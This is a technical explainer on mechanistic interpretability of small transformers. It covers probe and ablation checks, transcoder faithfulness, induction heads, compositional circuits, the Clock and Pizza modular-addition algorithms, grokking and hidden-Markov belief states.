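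Across five runs, removing the features common to both rankings changed 10.5 percent of answers. Removing an equal number that ranked highly only for the probe changed 5.9 percent, and removing random features changed 1.0 percent. Removing a larger set of common features changed up to 27 percent. The probe's own features therefore had some effect, but they were a poor guide to what mattered most. Negative results call for caution because a researcher who removes a probe's direction and sees no effect may have left in place the direction that the model uses.

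### The right output by another mechanism

Some researchers replace part of a model with something easier to interpret, then study the replacement. A transcoder, for example, replaces a feed-forward layer. It learns to predict the layer's output from the layer's input while activating as few of its own units as possible. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how a transcoder can predict the output well and still misrepresent how the layer calculates it.

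The layer that Olah replaces with a transcoder computes the absolute value of each input number separately, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$. When trained on random inputs, the transcoder learns the same two units for each number. Olah then repeats one input, $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\ldots)$, so that it makes up about 5 percent of the training data. The transcoder now develops a unit that detects $p$ and outputs $p$. This lowers its sparsity penalty, because one active unit replaces three. The original layer has no such unit and processes $p$ like any other input.

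Suppose this unit outputs $p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ and the other units output zero near $p$. At $p$, the transcoder correctly outputs 1 for each of the first three numbers. If the first input rises to 1.1, the original layer outputs 1.1, 1 and 1, but the transcoder outputs 1.1 for all three. Anyone reading the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the three numbers influence one another.

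Olah's remedy is to train the transcoder to match both the layer's output and how that output responds to small changes in the input. This removed the memorising unit in his toy example, though some other units stayed slightly off. He calls the work very preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in all of it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a related failure in another toy model, where a transcoder spanning several layers turned a multi-step calculation into a sum of single steps.

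### Checks for a claim of use

A researcher who claims that a model uses a variable should be able to answer the following questions.

1. Does the probe beat both the raw inputs and an untrained copy of the network? If not, the variable may be decodable without the model having learned to compute it.
2. Did the ablation remove the variable, and early enough? A new probe, fitted after the ablation, should fail. The ablation must also come before the step that supposedly reads the variable. It helps to run the same test on a variable the model cannot do without, since a test that misses that one proves little about the others.
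3. Does the effect go beyond general damage? Random directions or connections in equal number should do less, and swapping in a different value should produce the particular answer that the hypothesis predicts. Donors that differ only in other variables should leave the answer alone.
4. Does the effect survive when later units stay within their normal ranges? Liu and Chen test this by clamping each unit to the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer. Grant and colleagues also recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from their usual distribution, and repeating it in different contexts.
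5. Does a negative result hold when the researcher removes likely backups at the same time, and in models trained from other random starting weights?
6. Does the result depend on arbitrary choices? *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the value that replaces the removed activation, the measure of the effect and the inputs that supply the comparison.

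To support a claim about geometry, the researcher must also move an activation along the proposed line or circle and check that the output changes as expected for that shape at each step, including steps between the values used to find the shape.

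## Symbols, positions and roles

In the truth-encoding model, every subject has one correct attribute, so training can store the pair in the weights. Other pairs appear only in the text the model is reading. If a story introduces a character called Orla Venn, the next "Orla" may well be followed by "Venn", even if the two names never occurred together in the training data. To predict "Venn", a model has to represent a symbol's identity separately from its position and its role, such as coming just before another symbol.

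### Copying with an induction head

An induction head predicts *b* after the second *a* in a sequence of the form "a b … a". The mechanism needs two attention heads in different layers, and it seems to occur in nearly all transformer language models. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) explains it by treating weight matrices as associative memories. The same construction can store facts about entities.

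An associative memory is a sum of outer products. The outer product $rc^\top$ of two vectors is a matrix that returns the response $r$ when multiplied by the cue $c$, if $c$ has length 1. Adding the matrices for several pairs gives

$$W=\sum_i r_i c_i^\top,\qquad Wc_j=\sum_i r_i\,(c_i^\top c_j)\approx r_j.$$

The approximation holds if different cues are nearly at right angles, so that their dot products are close to zero. Random vectors with many dimensions meet this condition. In 128 dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors typically has a magnitude of about 0.09.

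Suppose *a* is at position 5, *b* is at position 6, and *a* returns at position 12. Each position starts with the sum of a token embedding $e$ and a position vector $p$. To score an earlier position, a head multiplies the current position's vector by a matrix and then by the earlier position's vector. The copy takes three steps:

1. **Previous token.** The first-layer matrix is $\sum_t p_t\,p_{t-1}^\top$, which gives a high score only to the position just before the current one. At position 6, the head therefore reads *a* from position 5. It multiplies $e_a$ by a matrix $R$ and adds the result, so position 6 now contains $e_b+p_6+Re_a$.
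2. **Match.** The second-layer matrix is $\sum_k e_k\,(Re_k)^\top$, which pairs each symbol with its own $R$ version. Position 12 contains $e_a$, so position 6 gets a high score because it contains $Re_a$.
3. **Copy.** The second-layer head reads $e_b$ from position 6. An output memory turns it into the vector that raises the score of *b*.

The matrix $R$ separates the symbol from its role. The vector $e_a$ marks a position where the token is *a*, and $Re_a$ marks a position where the previous token was *a*. If $R$ left vectors unchanged, the second head would attend to the earlier *a* as well as to *b*. The matching memory must contain *a* and the output memory must contain *b*, but no matrix has to contain the pair. The model can therefore copy *b* after *a* even if the two never appeared together in training.

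To test this account, Bietti and colleagues generated text from the letter-pair frequencies in Shakespeare, but changed what followed a few trigger characters. Within a sequence, the same character always followed a given trigger, and the generator chose that character afresh for every sequence. They scored the model's predictions from each trigger's second occurrence onwards. A two-layer transformer with one head per layer was right over 99 percent of the time when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95 percent when they varied. A one-layer model was right about 55 percent of the time. With fixed triggers, the second-layer head responded only to those characters, as expected if the matching memory contained only them. With varying triggers, it responded to any repeated character.

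They then froze the embeddings and value matrices at random values and tracked how training filled each memory. The output memory formed first, which was possible while attention was still spread evenly because the character to be copied is always somewhere in the context. The matching memories began to form only after the output memory was in place. The model also learned ordinary letter-pair frequencies, which a feed-forward layer can store, before it learned to copy. Late in training, the output memory and the feed-forward layer both drifted slightly from their predicted forms, perhaps because the feed-forward layer had begun to use the copying head's output.

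These memories are linear, so their output for a sum of vectors is the sum of their outputs for each vector. Storing a special response to *a* and *b* occurring together would need a nonlinear layer.

### Finding the name that is not repeated

The missing-name task depends on a different role, that of the name that occurs only once. The model has to output "Mary" after "John Mary John" and "John" after "John Mary Mary". Adhikari solved this with two heads in one layer, whose outputs add up to the right name.

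One head is not enough because it multiplies a name by the same matrix wherever the name stands. If it copies all three names, the repeated one gets two contributions and therefore the highest score. At best, the head ignores the third name, which leaves the other two tied, as they were in Adhikari's single-head model.

Two attention heads can process the same name differently depending on its position. One attends to the two opening positions and adds the names there. The other attends mainly to the third position, and its output favours the right name over the repeated one. To check that position matters, Adhikari gave all the names the same embedding. The adding head's attention hardly changed, and the other head still attended mostly to the third position. A model trained without position vectors reached only about 70 percent accuracy.

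Adhikari also reports that the second head attends to whichever of the first two names is not repeated. In a single layer, a position's score depends only on the name and position vector there, so the third name cannot directly change how the scores of the first two compare. It can affect their attention weights only through the softmax, which makes the weights across all positions sum to one.

A two-layer model with one head per layer also solved the task, but it used the layers in sequence. Removing the first layer's output from the second layer's queries lowered accuracy by about 100 percent, compared with 93 percent for the values and 27 percent for the keys. In an induction head, by contrast, the earlier layer's output matters as part of the key.

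The training data included every possible sequence, so the model's perfect accuracy does not show that its circuit would work for names it had not seen together.

### Applying a rule to new symbols

*Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026) tested its model on new combinations. The model has an encoder, which processes the whole prompt at once, and a decoder, which produces the answer one token at a time. Each has two layers with eight heads per layer.

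A prompt might define A as red, B as blue and D as pink, and give one example of a function S: "B S D" means "pink blue pink". The model then has to give the meaning of "A S B". In the example, S outputs the colour of the third token, then the first, then the third again, so "A S B" means "blue red blue". The model trained on 10,000 such prompts and answered 94 percent of 2,000 new ones correctly. The new prompts could repeat single definitions from training, but not whole combinations.

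Tang and colleagues traced the answer through several attention heads. In the example of S, two of these heads collect, for each colour, the position of its letter and the position of the function symbol. They think the model subtracts one position from the other to get the letter's place in the expression, so that pink is marked as "third" and blue as "first". Removing either head destroyed the information about place.

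Other heads copy each letter's place in the question to its colour, which makes red "first" and blue "third". To produce an answer, a decoder head goes through the example's colours in order and reads the place attached to each. The output head then attends to the colour with the same place in the question. The circuit needs only the places from the example, so it can apply S to letters that are not in the example.

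This account predicts that if red carried "third" and blue carried "first", the output head would choose red where it would have chosen blue, and vice versa. Tang and colleagues kept the output head's queries fixed and swapped the position information of A and B at the start of this route, in the head that passes it from the question to the same letters in the definitions. A later head then passes this information on to the colours. The output head's attention moved to the other colour, as predicted, and shuffling the positions at random did not have this effect.

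The swap had a weaker effect on the answers, lowering accuracy from 94 to 76 percent. Two other decoder heads also contribute to the output, and removing any single head made little difference. The swap is good evidence that the model uses the place information, but this route accounts for only part of its behaviour.

Researchers have found activations in language models, called "function vectors", that represent a whole operation. Tang and colleagues trained linear probes on every position to identify the function, but the probes did no better than chance. A nonlinear code for the function could still exist, but the circuit they found does not need one.

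A larger version, with functions of up to five arguments, reached 96 percent accuracy and had a similar circuit. The original model can handle new symbols, but only in familiar positions. Moving the function symbol to the front, from "A S B" to "S A B", reduced its accuracy to chance.

### When training produces a general mechanism

A model needs a general copying mechanism only if memorised pairs fail often enough. In a simple case of this, Bietti and colleagues found that when the characters after the triggers followed ordinary letter-pair frequencies, the trained model did worse on unusual pairs. When the generator instead chose each of these characters with equal probability from all characters, the model did well on both common and unusual pairs.

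In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) attribute induction heads to hierarchy in the data. They trained the same 17-million-parameter transformer on two synthetic corpora, one generated by a grammar that expands documents into sections, paragraphs and sentences, and the other by an n-gram process, which chooses each token using only the few tokens before it. The grammar-trained model developed induction heads after about 6,000 steps, on a course similar to that of OLMo-1B, an open language model. The model trained on the n-gram corpus never developed them.

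The two corpora differ in more than hierarchy. The n-gram process uses the same probabilities in every sequence, so once a model has learned them, copying from text further back cannot improve its predictions. Bietti and colleagues' data also have no hierarchy, but the pairs change from sequence to sequence, and induction heads form. Rohweder and colleagues claim that hierarchy is sufficient, not that it is necessary. Their theoretical argument relies on a hidden variable that influences distant parts of a text, and a grammar is one way to provide such a variable.

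*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much memorisation hinders copying. It studies tasks in which a model predicts a token from a list of short blocks, including "a b … a" and the missing-name task. Renaming the tokens throughout a sequence produces another valid sequence, as long as any fixed pairs remain pairs. Averaged over all the data, training therefore cannot favour a particular token and can only strengthen general actions, such as attending to the previous position or finding the same symbol elsewhere. This explains why what the model learns also works for symbols that have not occurred together.

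For a two-layer model with one head per layer, Musat and colleagues prove that 28 such directions can describe the attention and output matrices, whatever the model's width. If the weights start within this set, training keeps them there. In experiments, learning was concentrated in four directions. Three form the induction head (attending to the previous token, matching and copying), and the fourth outputs a token's memorised partner. Training confined to these four followed nearly the same course as ordinary training.

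The memorising direction developed first. Once it works, the induction head gets a training signal only from cases where memorisation fails. Let $f_r$ be the share of queries about rare tokens, which have no memorised partner, and $f_v$ the share of the remaining queries where the right answer differs from the memorised one. The signal shrinks to approximately this fraction of its original strength:

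$$f_r+(1-f_r)f_v.$$

If both shares are 10 percent, 19 percent of the signal remains. If both are zero, almost none remains, and training does little to produce an induction head. If the relevant pair occurs three times in a long context instead of once, the signal is about three times as strong.

The proofs assume that embeddings are exactly orthogonal and that each head's value and output matrices stay fixed. They show that weights already within the 28 directions stay there, but not that weights get there from an ordinary random start, although the experiments suggest that they do. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) proves a similar result for a narrower task, with 19 directions, of which three form the induction head. In Musat and colleagues' three-layer models, three different pairs of layers could form an induction head, and the starting weights, rather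 than the data, determined which pair did.

### Shortcuts that block later learning

A model can also do well in training with a mechanism that fails on longer problems. *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (Redman, Johnson and Robinson, 2026) uses a task called LEGO (Learning Equality and Group Operations). Each problem is a chain of definitions in which each variable is set by applying an operation to the previous one. In the paper's main version, the operation either keeps the value or flips it, and two flips cancel. The definitions appear in shuffled order, so the model has to work out the chain.

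BERT and ALBERT, both trained from random weights, learned chains of four variables. BERT has different weights in each layer, while ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer and so repeats one operation. On the fifth and sixth variables of longer chains, BERT fell to chance, but ALBERT still did well.

Redman and colleagues then trained the models on a second and a third set of chains, each with a new symbol that played the same role as the old one, the flip. A model that represented the role separately should learn the new symbol faster. ALBERT did learn faster, but BERT benefited less, and one of its four runs failed to learn the new sets at all.

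Attention in smaller versions of the models suggests why. In ALBERT, each definition attended mostly to the one before it in the chain. In BERT's later layers, all the definitions attended to a single token in the first one. Redman and colleagues interpret BERT's pattern as a shortcut, but they did not intervene on the attention, so they have not shown that either model relies on these patterns. The number of parameters probably does not explain the difference, because in earlier work on LEGO, a thinner BERT with about as many parameters as ALBERT failed even on chains of the length it was trained on.

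Both architectures forgot each set almost completely when they learned the next. Mixing in 1 percent of the old examples largely prevented this but did not teach the models to combine symbols from different sets in one chain. On the fifth variable of these mixed chains, the small ALBERT scored about 35 percent without old examples and nearly 60 percent with them. It scored 85 percent when trained on mixed chains from the start.

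ALBERT reached a similar level when the researchers introduced mixed chains gradually, after it had learned a single set. A BERT trained this way did not catch up with one trained on mixed chains from the start. ALBERT therefore needed training examples in which symbols from different sets occurred together, but it could learn from them late in training. The order of training also mattered for BERT, apparently because it kept using the shortcut it had learned early.

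## Numbers arranged on circles

Unlike the symbols in the copying tasks, numbers are not interchangeable. Swapping 5 and 7 would make most sums involving them wrong, so a model that adds has to represent how the numbers relate to one another. Small transformers trained on modular addition often do this by placing the numbers on circles.

Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock face the modulus is 12, so 7 + 8 gives 3 instead of 15. Each hour takes up 30° of the circle, which puts 7 at 210° and 8 at 240°. These angles add up to 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, the position of 3. Representing numbers as angles makes the wrapping automatic, whereas on a straight line the model would need an extra step to check whether the sum had passed 12.

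### The Clock algorithm

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. The model receives two numbers and an equals sign and gives its answer at the equals sign. Each number is a separate token, so nothing in the input shows that 8 comes after 7. The model has four attention heads, a feed-forward layer of 512 neurons and no normalisation. The researchers trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs with weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights.

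The trained model places the numbers on several circles at once. On the circle with frequency $k$, each step from one number to the next covers an angle of $w_k=2\pi k/113$. The model does the following on each circle, in what researchers now call the Clock algorithm:

1. **Embed.** It turns $a$ into the point $(\cos w_ka,\ \sin w_ka)$, and $b$ likewise.
2. **Add the angles.** It combines the two points using the identities
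$$\cos w_k(a+b)=\cos w_ka\cos w_kb-\sin w_ka\sin w_kb,$$
$$\sin w_k(a+b)=\sin w_ka\cos w_kb+\cos w_ka\sin w_kb.$$
3. **Score the answers.** It gives each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos w_k(a+b-c)$. To get this, it multiplies the cosine from step 2 by $\cos w_kc$ and the sine by $\sin w_kc$, then adds the two products.

On the clock face, 7 is at (−0.87, −0.5) and 8 is at (−0.5, −0.87). Step 2 gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 for the cosine and 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 for the sine, and these are the coordinates of the point at 90°. In step 3, the answer 3 scores 1, while 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

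The model adds up the scores from all its circles to get the logits. One circle would be enough in principle, but with 113 numbers on it, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. Magnifying this gap takes large weights, which weight decay penalizes. Numbers that are neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on another, so several circles separate them much better. Nanda and colleagues' model used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

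The discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of 113 values as a sum of waves that each complete a whole number of cycles, revealed the circles. Only six frequencies were prominent in the embeddings, and the later layers used five of them. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained more than 85 percent of the variation in activity. Scores of the form in step 3 explained 95 percent of the variation in the logits.

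Ablations showed that the model uses these waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, and removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 percent. The feed-forward layer passes its result to the output along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss, and removing them made the model worse than uniform guessing. These results also support the claim about geometry, because the identities work only for points on a circle.

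### The Pizza algorithm

Step 2 multiplies one number's coordinates by the other's. Attention can do this, because a head multiplies the values it moves by weights that depend on the input. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, took this ability away from some of their networks by fixing the attention weights at a constant. The networks still learned to add perfectly, modulo 59, and still placed the numbers on circles. They used what Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two points and then doubles the angle of the result. The average is

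$$\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The average of the points for 7 and 8 on the clock face is (−0.68, −0.68), which is at 225° and 0.97 from the centre. Doubling 225° gives 450°, or 90°, which is again the position of 3. The numbers 1 and 2 also add to 3. Their average is at 45°, on the other side of the centre, and doubling that also gives 90°. The averages of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, and doubling the angle gives the same result for both halves of the line.

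A network can double an angle without multiplying, because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is approximately $\cos 2t$, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. If the average has coordinates $x$ and $y$, then $|x|-|y|$ gives the new cosine and $(|x+y|-|x-y|)/\sqrt2$ the new sine. For 7 and 8, these are 0 and 0.97, a point at 90°. The score for each answer is then

$$\left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w_k(a+b-c).$$

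The extra factor is the average's distance from the centre, which is zero for opposite numbers. The numbers 1 and 7, at 30° and 210°, average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8. The network therefore has the same point for both pairs and cannot tell them apart, even though their sums are 8 and 10. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs have averages so close to the centre that small errors can obscure them.

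Using several circles therefore also helps the Pizza algorithm, since a pair of numbers that is nearly opposite on one circle may not be on the next. When Zhong and colleagues left a constant-attention network with only one circle, it got 32.8 percent of sums right, compared with 91.4 percent with three circles. Its embeddings also contained three weaker circles, on which the nearly opposite pairs from the first three lie close together. With all six circles, the network made no errors.

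### Telling the two apart

The Pizza algorithm starts by adding the two vectors, so a small change to either has the same effect on the scores. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of changing one vector depends on the other. Zhong and colleagues measured how similar the two effects are by taking the cosine between two gradients. The cosine averaged 99 percent in their constant-attention network and 33 percent in one with ordinary attention.

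The algorithms also differ in that only the Pizza score for the right answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Zhong and colleagues defined a measure called distance irrelevance, which is 0 if the difference between the numbers accounts for all the variation in the right answer's score. It was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention. When they isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation in the resulting scores, and the Clock formula explained 75 percent.

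Among networks trained with a mixture of constant and learned attention, the algorithm changed quite sharply from Pizza to Clock as the share of learned attention rose. In wider networks, the change came at a higher share. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34 percent of the one-layer networks that had mastered the task passed a strict test for circular embeddings, as did between 6 and 12 percent of those with two to four layers. In some of the others, the numbers lay along lines or looping three-dimensional curves, patterns the paper does not explain.

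Even the networks classed as Pizza are not purely so. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, studied how their neurons double the angle. Each neuron responds most strongly to averages at one angle and gives most support to the answer at twice that angle. With many neurons whose angles are evenly spread, the sum of their outputs approximates an integral. Writing $s$ for the average's angle, $w_k(a+b)/2$, it is

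$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}[\cos(s+\phi)]\cos(w_kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos w_k(a+b-c).$$

Each neuron contributes one rectangle to an estimate of the area under a curve. Yip and colleagues confirmed this in another 150 transformers. They also found that the networks carry a secondary wave at twice each main frequency, which compensates where averaging fails. This makes the networks' overall scores look more like the Clock's than the Pizza formula predicts.

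### One algorithm or two

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza are both cases of an approximate Chinese remainder algorithm. By the Chinese remainder theorem, remainders identify a number smaller than the modulus if the divisors share no factors and multiply to the modulus. On a clock face, the modulus is 12, so the divisors can be 3 and 4. To add 7 and 8, first divide each by 3. The remainders are 1 and 2, so the sum leaves 0. When 7 and 8 are divided by 4, the remainders are 3 and 0, so the sum leaves 3. The only number from 0 to 11 that leaves 0 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4 is 3, which is the answer.

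On some circles, numbers are grouped by remainder. At frequency 4, each step covers 120°, so numbers that leave the same remainder after division by 3 land on the same point. At frequency 3, the numbers land on four points, one for each remainder after division by 4. A neuron tuned to one of these points responds to the set of numbers that land there, called a coset.

With a prime modulus such as 113, no two numbers share a point on a circle. A neuron tuned to one part of a circle still responds to a group of numbers that lie close together there, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Each frequency favours a different group containing the answer, and only the right answer is near the centre of every group.

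If frequencies are random and each neuron follows a single wave, the number of frequencies needed provably grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By the proof's formula, six frequencies are enough for modulus 113 to give a 90 percent chance that the right answer outscores every other answer by more than a tenth of its own score. Eight are enough for modulus 1,130.

They tested the theory on feed-forward networks and transformers with one to four layers. The number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically. Waves fitted the first-layer neurons closely, and replacing the neurons with those waves mostly left accuracy unchanged. Later layers of transformers needed more complicated combinations of waves. With modulus 66, every type of network favoured frequencies that produce exact cosets.

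This is better evidence for wave-like neurons and a small number of frequencies than for the remainder theorem. As McCracken and colleagues acknowledge, any neuron that follows a wave fits their definition of an approximate coset. They originally expected networks to use exact remainders, but broadened the idea after finding that networks often learned only one frequency that divided the modulus, alongside others that did not. The preference at modulus 66 is the most specific support for their account.

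*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) challenges the distinction more directly. It treats all the neurons that belong to one representation as a single object, compares hundreds of circuits, and concludes that networks with constant attention and networks with learned attention implement the same algorithm using geometrically equivalent representations.

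Whether two networks do the same thing depends on the level of description. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between what a system computes, the method it uses and the physical mechanism that carries out the method. McCracken and colleagues apply this distinction to the earlier disagreements. All the successful networks compute the same function, and those with circles also share a broad method. They combine angles on several circles and add up the scores, but Clock and Pizza combine the angles differently.

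The broad description predicts how many frequencies a network needs as the modulus grows, and the detailed one predicts which sums go wrong when only one circle is left. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, the Pizza network failed when the two numbers were particular distances apart, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on distance.

### How training produces the circles

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives an explanation of why training produces the circles that solve the task, for a simpler network without attention. The network has 512 neurons and adds modulo 23. Each neuron's random initial weights contain a mixture of all 11 possible frequencies. After training, each neuron has a single frequency, and together the neurons cover all 11.

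Within a neuron, each frequency has a strength $\alpha$ in the input weights and $\beta$ in the output weights. It also has a phase in each, which says where the wave peaks. Let $D$ be the difference between twice the input phase and the output phase. With $p$ for the modulus, while the weights are small, they change approximately according to

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}=2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D,\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}=p\,\alpha^2\cos D,$$
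$$\frac{dD}{dt}=-p\left(4\beta-\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\right)\sin D.$$

No frequency appears in another's equations, so the frequencies develop independently and compete only in how fast they grow. Training brings $D$ towards zero, which He and colleagues call phase alignment. A frequency's strengths grow faster when $D$ is near zero and when they are already large, so a strong, well-aligned frequency increases its lead over the rest. For example, once $D$ is zero and $\alpha$ has settled at $\sqrt2\,\beta$, the output strength grows as $d\beta/dt=2p\beta^2$. If one frequency then has a 10 percent lead over another, it will have grown a hundredfold by the time the other has grown tenfold. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency wins.

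Phase alignment produces the same doubling that Yip and colleagues found in transformers. Each neuron also supports some wrong answers, but these errors largely cancel when the neurons' phases are evenly spread. For an idealised network whose neurons square their inputs instead of using ReLU, He and colleagues calculate that the right answer gets the highest peak and the double of each number being added gets a false peak half as high. For 7 + 8 modulo 23, the main peak is at 15 and the false peaks are at 14 and 16.

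They also replaced ReLU in a trained network with other functions, without retraining the network. It still answered every sum correctly with the absolute value or the square, both of which can double an angle. Accuracy fell to about 4 percent, no better than guessing, with $x$ or $x^3$, which cannot double an angle.

Their derivation splits the weights into waves from the start, so it doesn't explain why waves are the right units. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao et al., 2026) starts from the statistics of the training data instead. Knowing one of the two numbers doesn't narrow down the answer, since every answer is equally likely. The informative statistic is which answer occurs with each value of the other number when the first is fixed. If the first number is 3, the answer is always the other number shifted three places round the circle. Shifting a wave changes its phase but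 not its frequency. When the starting weights are small, the terms that dominate training consist of such shifts, so they do not mix frequencies.

In this account, a neuron survives weight decay only if its starting weights let some frequency grow fast enough, and that frequency then dominates the neuron. The other neurons shrink towards zero. Wang and colleagues tested different amounts of weight decay on data in which 10 percent of the training answers were wrong. Without weight decay, the network memorised every training answer and got none of the unseen sums right. With a small amount, it learned nearly all the unseen sums but still memorised the wrong answers. With five times that amount, it forgot the wrong answers and still generalised, and with ten times that amount, it failed to learn. The method also correctly predicted the frequencies a network develops for XOR, a different operation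 that compares numbers bit by bit.

### Grokking

A network trained on only some of the sums can memorise them long before it can solve the rest. Researchers call the delayed jump in accuracy on unseen examples grokking. Nanda and colleagues' transformer soon got all its training sums right, but its accuracy on the rest stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the data.

Because they knew the algorithm, they could follow its development before the jump. They used two progress measures, which change more gradually than test performance. Restricted loss is the model's loss when only the five key frequencies remain in its logits, so it falls as the Clock algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the model's loss on the training sums when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the model stops relying on memorised answers.

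During the first 1,400 passes, the model memorised the training examples, and excluded loss fell together with training loss. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall as the model replaced memorised answers with the general algorithm, but the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Test loss then dropped suddenly between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the drop was delayed because these remnants act as noise and interfere with the general algorithm.

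Weight decay drives the change from memorisation to circles because the circles need smaller weights. The transformers did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation. With enough training data, the delay disappeared. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also divides the model into a trigonometric part and a memorising part, and hypothesises that no other circuits matter much for the loss.

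The competition between frequencies only partly fits this timeline. When He and colleagues trained their network on 75 percent of the sums, the frequencies were already competing while the network memorised, which gave it a rough version of the wave solution that fitted the training sums. Weight decay then removed the losing frequencies, and test loss fell. The overall size of the weights was still growing at that stage, whereas in Nanda and colleagues' transformer it had been falling since the circuit began to form. The experiments differ in architecture, training data and amount of weight decay, any of which might explain the discrepancy.

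Restricted and excluded loss depend on the frequencies the finished model uses, so researchers can calculate them only after training. Nanda and colleagues could explain the jump afterwards, but they had no general way to predict when such a jump would occur.

### What is exceptional about the task

Modular addition is exactly symmetric, in that raising one of the numbers by 1 always moves the answer one place round the circle. Waves suit this symmetry, but other operations need a different arrangement. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines a transformer that multiplies modulo 113. With the numbers in their usual order, the transformer's embeddings appear to contain a jumble of frequencies. But every number from 1 to 112 is a power of the same base, modulo 113, and multiplying numbers adds their exponents. The paper finds that only a few frequencies remain when the numbers are ordered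 by exponent, and that the network multiplies by adding exponents on a circle.

With a smaller modulus such as 7, the number 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. An analyst who tried only the usual order would have concluded that the network had no simple structure. Researchers have also found circular number representations in large language models, whose training text has no such exact symmetry.

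The task is also small enough to check completely. It has 12,769 input pairs and 113 possible answers, so Nanda and colleagues could compare their formula with all 1.4 million logits. Nobody can check every input to a language model, so an explanation that fits the tested inputs may fail on others.

Finally, much of the theory leaves out attention. The derivations by He and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues apply to two-layer networks without it, and assume very small starting weights. He and colleagues' proofs also mostly use squaring instead of ReLU and train on every possible sum, which leaves no unseen sums for testing generalisation. Their network covers every frequency, while Nanda and colleagues' transformer used five. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either trainable embeddings or another layer to a feed-forward network reduces the number of frequencies from about half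 the modulus to a handful, but they do not know why.

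## Beliefs about a hidden state

A weather diary from the island leaves the season uncertain, unlike modular addition, where the two numbers determine the answer. A model can only work out how probable each season is and forecast accordingly. The island is an easy case because the season never changes within a diary, and only the number of rainy days matters. If the season could change overnight, recent days would matter more than early ones, and the model would have to revise its estimate after every day.

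A hidden Markov model is a data-generating process that is always in one of several hidden states. At each step it emits a token and moves to a state, possibly the same one, with probabilities that depend only on the state it was in before the step. An observer sees the tokens but not the states. The belief state is the list of probabilities that an ideal observer, who knows the rules of the process, assigns to the hidden states after seeing the tokens so far.

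These probabilities are never negative and add up to 1. All lists that meet these conditions form a shape called the probability simplex, which is a line segment for two hidden states and a triangle for three. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal probability for all states.

### Two updates by hand

The Mess3 process has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. Each state has a different most likely token, which it emits with probability $\alpha$, and the process moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used $\alpha=0.85$ and $x=0.05$ in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. At each step, the process therefore stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the resulting state's most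 likely token with probability 0.85, or each of the other two with probability 0.075.

Suppose the observer first assigns probability one third to each of the three states and then sees an A. State 1 emits A with probability 0.85, and the other two states each emit it with probability 0.075. Multiplying each of these probabilities by one third and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the observer's new belief, (0.85, 0.075, 0.075).

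A second A arrives. The observer first allows for a possible move, which makes the probability of state 1

$$0.85\times0.9+0.075\times0.05+0.075\times0.05=0.7725$$

and leaves 0.11375 for each of the others. Multiplying these by the probabilities of an A gives 0.6566, 0.0085 and 0.0085. Rescaled, the new belief is (0.975, 0.013, 0.013).

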